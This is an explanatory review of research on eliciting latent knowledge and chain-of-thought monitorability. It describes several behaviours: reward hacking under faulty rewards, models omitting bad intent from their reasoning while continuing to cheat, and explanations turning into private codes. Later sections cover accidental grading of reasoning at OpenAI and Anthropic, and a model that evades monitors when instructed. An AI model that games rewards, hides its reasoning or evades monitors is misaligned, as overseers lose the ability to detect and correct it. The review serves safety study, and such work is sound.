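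These results leave the question open. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. For now, the 2021 report recommends training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. The reasoning is that a reporter that has learned to simulate people should raise an alarm only when people would. This no longer holds if training rewards any of the reporters for alarming answers.

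### What experiments have added

Later experiments have mostly addressed the easier question of whether researchers can extract a fact from a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) when the model's answers contradict that fact. They often can. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied *quirky* language models, which give wrong answers in some circumstances. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes recovered the right answers from these models' activations. A linear probe is about the simplest method possible, since it only takes a weighted sum of the activations.

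Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. Their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used models that act on a fact while denying that they know it, for example by writing replies that suit a female user but denying that they know the user's gender. The most effective methods in that study supplied the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, without examining the model's internals.

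This is good evidence that a model can give a false answer even when it contains the truth and the truth is not hard to reach. It is weaker evidence about the harder cases in the 2021 report. The researchers had planted the secrets, so they could tell when a method had worked, and each secret could be named in ordinary English. In the report's counterexamples, the predictor's states have no simple match for the human concept, and the overseer cannot check the answer.

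The worry that an explainer answers from the visible evidence also applies to newer systems, in which one language model is trained to read another's activations and describe them in English. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the usual objection is that the reader may just restate the text the other model is processing, without using its activations. A human simulator that works from the video does much the same. The paper tested such readers on models that hinted at a secret word but never wrote it, and the readers' explanations stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The readers therefore did more than copy, although someone who saw only the hints might sometimes have guessed the word.

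### When the explanation becomes a private code

Designers who distrust human graders might replace them with a second network that reads the robot's report and has to work out where the parcel is. The robot earns a higher grade when this network is right, so it now benefits from reporting the five falls. But nothing requires the robot to report them in English. "I carried the parcel to bay 4 and set it down" could mean that the parcel stayed put, and "I set the parcel down after carrying it to bay 4" that it fell. Training the two networks together can produce this convention, and the supervisor will read the same reassuring story in both cases. A report with ten such choices between two wordings could carry any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages.

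The Alignment Research Center objected to proposals from entrants who wanted to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI system. Restricting the reporter to short, fixed answers keeps it from choosing its wording, but it could still pass information through its answers to questions that people cannot settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Researchers had already seen something like this in text classifiers. In a 2016 design by Lei and colleagues, a generator picks a few words from a review as the *rationale*, and a predictor trained alongside it judges the review from those words alone. The generator reads the whole review, so it can work out the verdict and choose words that signal it to the predictor. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) tested the design on beer reviews, which often begin with the beer's colour. The rationales suggested that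 the generator had learned to use some colour words to signal a positive verdict and others to signal a negative one. This code did not work especially well, since the system's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a predictor that read the full review. It also made the rationales poor explanations, because a reader who saw "amber" as the reason for a good rating would not learn what was good about the beer.

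The predictor also depended on those rationales, since it had nothing else to go on. Changing an explanation's words can therefore change the action even when the explanation doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The same problem can arise in a concept bottleneck model, which scores concepts that people have named, such as "the parcel is heavy", and then decides from the scores alone. To a person, scores of 0.81 and 0.82 both mean "heavy", but the model may use the difference to pass other information to its later layers, which researchers call leakage.

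The most ambitious recent systems of this kind are natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in 2026. One model turns an activation into a few English phrases, and a second turns the phrases back into an activation. The first model earns more reward the closer the result is to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this rewards a text for identifying the activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its contents. The training starts from summaries in ordinary English and penalises the first model for moving far from that style, which keeps the phrases readable but doesn't check whether they are true.

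*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev that fits this criticism. The explanations were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

However, some evidence suggests that the explanation is not wholly a private code. When a language model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which matches the plain English meaning of the edit. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments, including a similar one on reward hacking, link the activation to the model's choice. But they doubt that the experiments settle what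 the activation is, because a belief, a representation of the instructions and a leaning towards one output could all respond in the same way.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of a private code. Dingeto built small artificial stories and market scenes from templates, so that the true content of every activation was known, then changed one claim at a time in each explanation to see whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false claims. One of these concerned a detail the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it.

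Dingeto then replaced the second network with one that had never trained with the first. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims had affected the original second network, but only 8% to 23% affected the replacement. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not just because the replacement was worse at reading claims.

Larger systems do not necessarily fail in the same way. Dingeto also examined a publicly released autoencoder for a seven-billion-parameter language model. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims in the explanations. The true share is probably higher, since the test often missed topics that the activations were known to contain. Still, Dingeto thinks that most of the specific facts were missing from the activations and that the score reflected the general gist. The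 explanations failed to describe details but showed no sign of a code.

Rewarding the explainer for claims that the reconstruction depends on did not help. It learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which raised the reward without improving the individual claims. Training the model under examination so that a simple probe could read chosen facts from its activations did work. In the artificial scenes, the codes then disappeared, and new explainers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. In a small pretrained language model, they did so a little under half the time. These results come from one researcher's preprint and apply only to facts that the designers thought to choose.

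Replacing the reader with a new network would expose a robot that had hidden the five falls in its word order, because the new network would not have learned the convention. It would not expose a human simulator, because its false report of "in the bay" means the same thing to every reader. An engineer could catch a robot that simulates the graders by pushing some parcels off the shelf, out of the graders' sight, and checking whether the robot reports them. If the engineer's answers were then used in training, the robot could learn to simulate the engineer instead, and it would omit only the falls that the engineer had not thought to stage.

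## What happened when language models' reasoning came under training pressure?

Language models penalised in training for showing bad intent in their reasoning learned to leave it out but kept misbehaving. Yan and Hewitt treat this as established, as do Fu, Li and colleagues in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026). Anwar, Bakker and colleagues observed it again in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), on three kinds of task where a model could earn the reward by cheating. When they also rewarded reasoning that a monitor judged honest, the monitor became less accurate on all three.

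With the extra reward from the monitor, cheating on short programming problems declined at first, then returned once the monitor no longer detected it. The simple model of the warehouse robot predicts the same sequence for a robot that starts out candid. On the other two tasks, cheating still spread, but more slowly than without the extra reward.

Yan and Hewitt's own experiment put no reward on the reasoning, so it tests whether reasoning stays informative when nobody grades it.

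### A faulty reward on the output alone

Yan and Hewitt used three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. For each task, they trained one copy of each model on a true reward, which matched the instructions in the prompt, and another on a faulty reward, which reinforced something else.

- *Length.* The prompt sets a word limit, which the original model exceeded only about one time in ten. The true reward pays for staying within the limit and the faulty reward pays for exceeding it.
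- *Judging.* The model divides one point between two answers that people liked equally, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The true reward is highest for an even split, and the faulty reward is highest for giving Gemini 0.9.
- *Coding.* The model solves programming problems with ten tests each. The true reward requires it to pass all ten, while the faulty reward pays only if it passes some and fails others.

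The monitor was another language model, gpt-5.6-luna. It read the task, the stated purpose and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the monitored model was pursuing that purpose. The copies with the faulty reward hacked in 87% of runs on average, and the copies with the true reward in 5%. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking runs.

The monitorability score combines the share of hacks that the monitor catches with the share of innocent runs that it leaves alone. Suppose that the faulty-reward copy hacks in 60 of 100 runs and the true-reward copy in 15 of 100. About 15 of the 60 hacks might have happened anyway, so the faulty reward accounts for the other 45, or 75%. If the monitor flags 18 of the 60, its raw catch rate is 30%, and dividing by 75% gives 40%. Suppose also that it correctly passes 90% of the faulty-reward copy's innocent runs and 90% of the true-reward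 copy's runs. Then the score is

0.40 × √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.36.

Dividing by 75% assumes that all 18 flags fell on hacks that the faulty reward caused. Fu and colleagues show that this gives the highest catch rate consistent with the data. In the example, 15 of the flags could have fallen on the hacks that would have happened anyway. Then only 3 of the other 45 hacks, about 7%, would have been caught, so the true rate is between 7% and 40%. Their proof concerns a change to the prompt, but the same counting works for a change of reward. The upper and lower limits are equal when the true-reward copy never hacks, as on the length and judging tasks, so only the coding scores may be too high.

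| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, faulty reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | 0% | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The ranges cover the three models, and the average score is 0.13. On the length and judging tasks, a monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. However, the score heavily penalizes cautious monitors. One that caught 18% of hacks and never raised a false alarm would score only 0.18, even though its alarms would be worth acting on. The main problem in the experiment was missed hacks.

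On the length task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the word limit, then wrote answers up to about three times that length. On the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. The coding results varied widely between training runs. The monitor could find the fault in a program when the reasoning included a draft of it, but in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A better monitor helped only a little. The average score with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini was 0.04, and on the judging task the stronger monitor made almost no difference.

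Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reason mainly about what the prompt contains while learning to do whatever earns the reward. To test whether the explicit contradiction between the prompt and the reward caused this, they removed the word limit from the prompt. The average score on the length task changed little, from 0.21 to 0.19. It rose for gpt-oss-120b, which had begun to list many topics to cover, a fair sign that a long answer was coming.

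A model can also favour Gemini or write past a limit without planning, so the argument from necessity gives little protection on these tasks, and the monitor has to rely on the model's propensity to write down its reasons. Coding takes more thought, and in the coding task a draft in the model's reasoning revealed the hack.

The reasoning still influenced the output. When Yan and Hewitt gave the original models reasoning written by the hacking copies and let them finish the answer, the original models exceeded the limit on the length task 85% to 93% of the time. The long lists of topics in the reasoning led to long answers, even though the reasoning did not mention aiming to exceed the limit. An explanation can therefore influence the output and still be of little use to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor gains from reading the reasoning only if it carries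 information about the output, but that this is not sufficient, because the information may concern something other than the misbehaviour.

### Putting the reward into the prompt

If models discuss what is in their prompts, a developer could put a description of the reward there. The difficulty is that a developer who knew what was wrong with the reward would simply fix it. Yan and Hewitt therefore infer the description from a first training run, in four steps:

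1. Every ten training steps, the model answers 50 prompts set aside for the purpose, and the developer stores the answers with their rewards.
2. Another language model sees answers to the five prompts with the most varied rewards, and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The developer tries each description in the original model's prompt, and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
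4. Training starts again from the original model, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts.

In the last step, each update treats the attempt as a response to the ordinary prompt, without the description, so the model learns to state what the reward favours even when nobody has told it. Only half of the attempts are generated with the description because, in early trials, nearly all the reasoning that followed it mentioned the reward. Good and bad attempts mentioned the reward equally often, so training did not reinforce mentioning it.

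The monitor now caught 85% of hacks instead of 18%. The table shows two scores, each averaged over the three models. The hack score is explained above. The reward score measures how well the monitor can identify from the reasoning which reward a copy had trained on, whether or not the copy hacked in that run.

| Task | Hack score, before and after | Reward score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
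| Judging | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

After this training, the reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". This reasoning also seems to have contributed to the hacking. When the original models were given it on coding problems, their hacking rate was on average 28 percentage points higher than with the earlier reasoning.

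The two coding scores differ largely because of how they are defined. A program that fails all ten tests earns nothing from the faulty reward, so it does not count as a hack. If the reasoning includes a plan for a buggy solution and the program then fails all ten tests, the monitor's alarm counts as false under the hack score.

Other false alarms were real mistakes. On the judging task, the inferred description of the true reward was that it favoured a tie regardless of quality. The monitor flagged models that repeated this, although they were doing what the developers wanted. On the coding task, one description of the true reward was that it scored programs by their resemblance to standard solutions, when it only ran the tests.

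The models also kept hacking, in 79% of runs, down from 87%. Most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b on the length task, where its hack rate fell from 100% to 45%. The inferred description may be more useful to a developer than the retraining. According to one description, responses over the 1,351-word limit received high reward, and anyone who read that could correct the reward before training again. It is not yet known whether answers to five prompts would expose a subtler fault.

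### When training on outputs changes the reasoning

On the length and judging tasks, reasoning and output diverged mainly because the output changed. The models adopted a new behaviour, but in their reasoning they kept describing the task as the prompt did. In spillover, by contrast, training aimed only at actions or outputs also changes the explanations.

The other cause, besides the shared weights, is that the model reads its reasoning before it answers. If reckless reasoning tends to lead to answers that lose reward, training makes such reasoning rarer. This pressure is weaker if the model can learn to write a careful answer after reckless reasoning.

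Korbak and colleagues are optimistic partly because a reasoning model's chain of thought can contain things that the output would lose reward for showing, such as an intention to misbehave. They compare the chain of thought to the model's activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. Spillover weakens this separation between reasoning and output.

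The collapse to "Output code" looks like an example, since Yan and Hewitt did not grade the reasoning for brevity. However, there may have been some indirect pressure, because a run that used up its token allowance received a reward of −1, which would favour shorter reasoning under any task reward.

Anwar and colleagues found that even when they rewarded only the output, their monitor became much less accurate on two of three tasks, one in mathematics and one in translating mathematical statements into a formal language. The models wrote reasoning that seemed genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw in the reward. On the third task, programming, this decline appeared only when the monitor's verdict was part of the reward.

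*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score reasoning on legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how completely it accounts for the answer). When Anwar and colleagues applied these measures, legibility was close to the maximum throughout. On two of the tasks, coverage was higher for models trained against the monitor than for models trained on the task alone, although the monitor was less accurate on the models trained against it. Apparently, a plausible and seemingly full account can score well on coverage even when it leaves out the cheating.

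### When monitorability rises

Training on outputs can also make reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models (1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters) on questions whose answers a program could check. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for using the required layout. They trained some versions on just one of mathematics, code, science or instruction following (prompts with checkable demands that the answer must meet exactly), and others on mixtures.

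To measure monitorability, Xiong and colleagues added misleading hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model chose B, a monitor that was given the hint judged whether the reasoning showed the hint's influence. The score used the same formula as Yan and Hewitt's hack score, but they calculated it separately for each question and skipped questions on which the hint had no effect.

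| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures average both models over several areas of testing. The early gains are slightly inflated because each comes from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and chance alone would raise the best of several scores. Still, the gains are too consistent across the kinds of data to dismiss easily.

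The gains depended heavily on the training data. Training on science questions slightly reduced the larger model's score on science, and reduced it much more on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance. Adding a final stage of instruction-following data to a mixture that had none raised the best average score from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one, although it also made the training longer. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Allowing responses of 8,192 tokens in training instead of 4,096 lowered its average from 0.36 to 0.29. Models that solved more problems did not reliably show more of their reasoning.

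Xiong and colleagues doubt that the reasoning had come to influence the answers more. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier text as it produces each new piece. Checkpoints with higher monitorability attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and tended to attend less to the reasoning while answering. The researchers warn of a false sense of monitorability, in which the answer depends on the prompt and the reasoning is only a convincing rationalisation. Higher scores also tended to go with more predictable responses, so the scores may have risen because the monitor had a narrower range of reasoning to interpret.

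Attention is weak evidence about causes, however, and a more direct test gave different results. Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, the larger model's checkpoints with higher monitorability scores followed the altered conclusion more closely, but this relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

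### Why the results might differ

Xiong and colleagues tested for the influence of a hint written in the prompt. A model that discusses its prompt more thoroughly will mention the hint more often, and the monitor only has to match that mention to the hint. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the history of rewards caused the hacking, and the prompt did not describe that history. If training made models reason more about the prompt, the score could therefore rise in Xiong and colleagues' experiment and stay low in Yan and Hewitt's. This would also explain why the monitor caught many more hacks after training with a description of the reward in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt criticise tests that rely on hints because a monitor can easily recognise a hint.

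The rewards also differed. Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and their hints pointed to wrong ones, so training never rewarded the behaviour that the monitor was looking for. Yan and Hewitt rewarded exactly that behaviour. Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. Their models were also fairly small and one of their tasks was also mathematics, but their rewards had flaws and the reasoning became less revealing.

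The type of test and the quality of the reward changed together, so these experiments cannot show which mattered more. A useful next step would be to train one model on a faulty reward, then test whether it mentions hints in its prompt and whether it mentions the hack it learned. If it mentioned the hints but not the hack, a good score on hints would be poor evidence that a model discloses reward hacking.

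### What researchers recommended

In July 2025, before any of these experiments, Korbak and colleagues published a position paper on how developers should respond to the risk of losing monitorability. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and wrote in a personal capacity. They asked developers of the most capable models to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the documents that accompany each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. A company that adopted a new architecture without readable reasoning, for example, would explain that decision when it released the model.

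The authors made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but a company might feel legal or reputational pressure to make the reasoning look safe, and doing so could damage monitorability.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers measure monitorability by common standards and use it as a key metric when making decisions about development and release. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to intervene during training to keep the reasoning monitorable, or train another model to translate it.

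The later experiments suggest that measuring monitorability regularly is more important than it seemed in 2025. Some companies have graded their models' reasoning by accident, but even a company that avoids doing so can lose monitorability through a faulty reward on the output. The choice of test also matters, because a company that relied on hint-based tests might see its scores rise while its models learned to hack the reward unnoticed.

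Korbak and colleagues did not ask developers to promise never to train on reasoning, because an unconditional promise could block useful safety methods. They recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety research, partly because more capable models may come to reason without words or hide their reasoning on purpose. They said it was still an open question what kinds and amounts of training pressure, direct or indirect, a model's reasoning can withstand before it becomes harder to monitor.

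## How much grading does it take to matter?

Researchers have mostly tested the effects of training pressure on a model's reasoning in runs far smaller than those behind commercial models. The evidence about full-sized runs comes from accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep the chain of thought hidden from whatever computes the reward, but in 2026 both reported that some of it had been exposed while they were training models they later deployed. These accidents are natural experiments, although in most cases there is no copy of the model trained without the mistake for comparison.

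### What the companies found

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models that act as graders in its reinforcement learning (RL) had received the chain of thought (CoT) along with the rest of the trajectory, the record of one attempt at a task. The models trained with these graders included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by an AI safety organisation that saw OpenAI's findings in draft. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI discovered the problem only when it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it over past training runs.

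OpenAI then looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- It followed its standard monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
- It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
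- It ran separate experiments that put pressure on the reasoning on purpose. The amounts it tried were not enough to change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one experiment, the pressure reached more samples than in any of the released models.

Anthropic had reported a larger exposure in April 2026, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the code that computes the reward access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, whose scores could depend on how the reasoning read. The affected episodes all involved one of three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

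Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had much effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning. One reassuring result was that replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not make its answers worse. This is good evidence, at least in mathematics, that the wording did not contain a private code. It doesn't show whether the reasoning leaves something out, because a paraphrase would leave it out too.

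Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier mistakes of this kind. Graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. The article also praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem, but it was published before OpenAI disclosed its own case.

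In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes estimates for several more models and describes them as lower bounds.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning, at least |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The 5.1% figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, so it is compatible with the earlier figure of 8%. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

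The August report was also less reassuring about the effect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, based on the model's results on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Anthropic saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. Both findings can be right if the reasoning leaves out more than it used to but doesn't contain more false statements.

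Comparing the companies gives only weak evidence that 1.5% is safe and 5% is not. OpenAI and Anthropic used different graders and tests, and Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6, which could affect how well it hides a side task. The percentages also don't account for how long the training lasted or how much the graders' scores depended on what they read.

The larger exposures would have been easy to catch. Redwood Research suggests that a person could have read 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning, the chance that none of those 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so reading 100 examples would reveal it at most 1% of the time. For errors that rare, engineers could alter the reasoning in many trajectories, keep everything else the same, and have a program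 check whether the reward changes.

### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about deploying the affected models. The 80% figure is one reviewer's judgement, not a calculation, but it is based on specific reasons.

Before the investigation, it was quite possible that seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores a lot and that the models had become much harder to monitor. OpenAI's tests would probably have detected either change. The remaining 20% covers effects too small or too narrow for those tests to detect.

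The comparison between graders has limited precision. Suppose two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree on 3% of trajectories because their prompts differ. If reading the reasoning changed the score on another 1%, the comparison might not reveal it. Redwood Research would have preferred the average difference, over many prompts, between the rewards from graders that can and can't see the reasoning, divided by the usual spread of rewards in training. That would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

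The monitorability score has a different limitation, in that it can stay the same while one rare kind of disclosure disappears. Redwood Research's example is a model that mentions, in 0.1% of its trajectories, that it has a goal of gaining power. The grader marks these trajectories down and is otherwise unaffected by the reasoning. It scores 1.5% of all trajectories, so the share in which it penalises a disclosure is

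1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%,

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which would be right if the model mentioned its goal in 1% of trajectories.) Over the course of training, the model stops mentioning the goal. Nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the score doesn't move, and the graders' scores differ far too rarely for the comparison to pick up.

Training can also easily remove a disclosure like this, because the model can do the task without writing it down. Redwood Research expects training against the chain of thought to weaken mainly what Korbak and colleagues call propensity (the model's tendency to reason in writing even when it doesn't have to) rather than necessity (its need to reason in writing to complete a hard task).

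If this had happened, a monitor might still work, because a model planning something damaging would probably have to reason about it, and the monitor could stop it then. But the developer would lose the warning that the model had such a goal. The model might also act on the goal in small ways that take no planning, and later models could acquire it if the developer trained them on this model's outputs.

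Redwood Research gives about a 3% chance that the accident made the models suppress power-seeking goals or other things that ought to worry a developer. OpenAI's staff thought this example unlikely and may well have had good reasons, but they could not share them. If one affected trajectory in a thousand had originally contained such a statement, someone who read 3,000 of them from early in training would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a program that searched for anomalies could have checked many more. But OpenAI has not published such a search, and Redwood Research says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

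### Why nobody can name a safe dose

Fifteen in a million sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on the number of penalised disclosures, and a percentage doesn't supply that number.

Suppose the warehouse robot mentions in one report out of a thousand that the light sensor is easy to fool. A grader reads 1.5% of the reports and penalises any such mention it finds. Suppose also, for illustration, that each penalty lowers the odds of another mention by 1%. After 69 penalties, the robot mentions the sensor half as often as it did at the start. Because the mentions become rarer during training, reaching 69 penalties takes about 6.7 million runs. If training lasts ten times as long with the same grading, the robot mentions the sensor one-eleventh as often as it did at the start.

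The other 98.5% of reports don't undo this. Nothing in those runs penalises or rewards the mention, so on average they leave the habit unchanged. Rarity gives some protection, because a robot that mentions the sensor once in a million reports would need 6.7 billion runs to halve that rate. If the penalty is only a tenth as large as the usual variation in reward, it takes a hundred or so penalised mentions to distinguish its effect from chance.

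A developer would need to know the 1% figure, which probably differs between models, training methods and kinds of statement. Redwood Research makes a similar assumption about weak pressure in general, that its effect adds up in proportion to its strength. If the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth as much variation in reward as everything else does, then a million trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as a hundred in which it determined the whole reward. This holds for the simplest policy gradient with small steps. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it in practice, but says that the teams who train frontier models probably know much more.

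Frontier training runs are so large that a tiny fraction of one can still be a lot of training. As a rough guess, Redwood Research supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking's run involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader reacted to the reasoning in 1% of the trajectories it scored, which OpenAI's comparison could have missed, the pressure reached

10¹³ × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens.

Redwood Research thinks it plausible that the run in OpenAI's accident involved more training than almost all the research on how quickly monitorability declines, and the model was also more capable. OpenAI's researchers know the true size of the run, but it is commercially sensitive, so outsiders lack the figure they need to compare the accident with published experiments.

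OpenAI's experiments are the best answer to this objection, since most of them applied pressure to more samples than the accident did. They make it unlikely that the accident changed the properties they measured. However, nearly every trajectory contains reasoning that sounds more or less confident, so training has many chances to change how confident it sounds, and researchers have many chances to notice. A statement that appears once in a thousand trajectories may not respond at the same rate. Redwood Research asked for experiments on such rare statements, which seems to be the most useful test a company could add.

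Knowing reliably how much grading is safe would not settle how far to trust a model's reasoning, because other kinds of training also change it. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a model can inherit reasoning habits from a predecessor that graders had affected. Spillover into the reasoning from training a model's outputs may matter more than either accident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't separate reasoning from output very sharply and sometimes think in the output, which graders are supposed to see. He doubts that the accidents are the main cause. For this reason, Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing direct grading.

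### Can models choose what their reasoning contains?

In the examples so far, training removes a statement gradually, and the model doesn't need to be able to edit its reasoning on purpose. A model with this ability, which researchers call *controllability*, could hide something the first time it had a reason to, with no grader involved.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from early 2026, describes a way to measure how well models can control their reasoning text. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction. Avoiding keywords is the closest of these to what a model would do to get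 past a monitor. The others mainly test whether the model can control the text at all.

The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still didn't follow it. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning made control harder. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the score slightly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of one open model with seven billion parameters by more than a factor of ten.

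The controllability scores of OpenAI's models had already begun to rise, although that last result might suggest that further training would keep them low. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), working with the evaluation organisation METR, lists 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. The same study found that a small amount of fine-tuning could roughly triple the average score of four open models, but did not find that this made them harder to monitor. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a forum post about OpenAI's measure, includes one reader's guess that GPT-5.1 may have gained more general control over its reasoning by learning to adapt the length of that reasoning to the problem. The post leaves the idea for others to test.

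GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored far higher, at 60.9%. Of the two earlier models tested alongside it, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Financial Express reports these figures from Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. They cover reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Longer reasoning lowers the score, so restricting the length makes the three models easier to compare, but it also means the earlier figures may not be directly comparable. The low score for GPT-5.5 Thinking also shows that the rise has not been steady.

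Monitorability fell at the same time. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's report of a "substantial decrease" from previous models. When testers told Astra to evade the monitor, its monitorability fell further, according to Financial Express. When they told it only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Even at the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, only the commands it sent to its tools, so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have nothing to read.

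None of this shows that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. A model with a high controllability score can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as leaving out a word, but it may never leave out anything important. OpenAI notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra conceals a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which it takes as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

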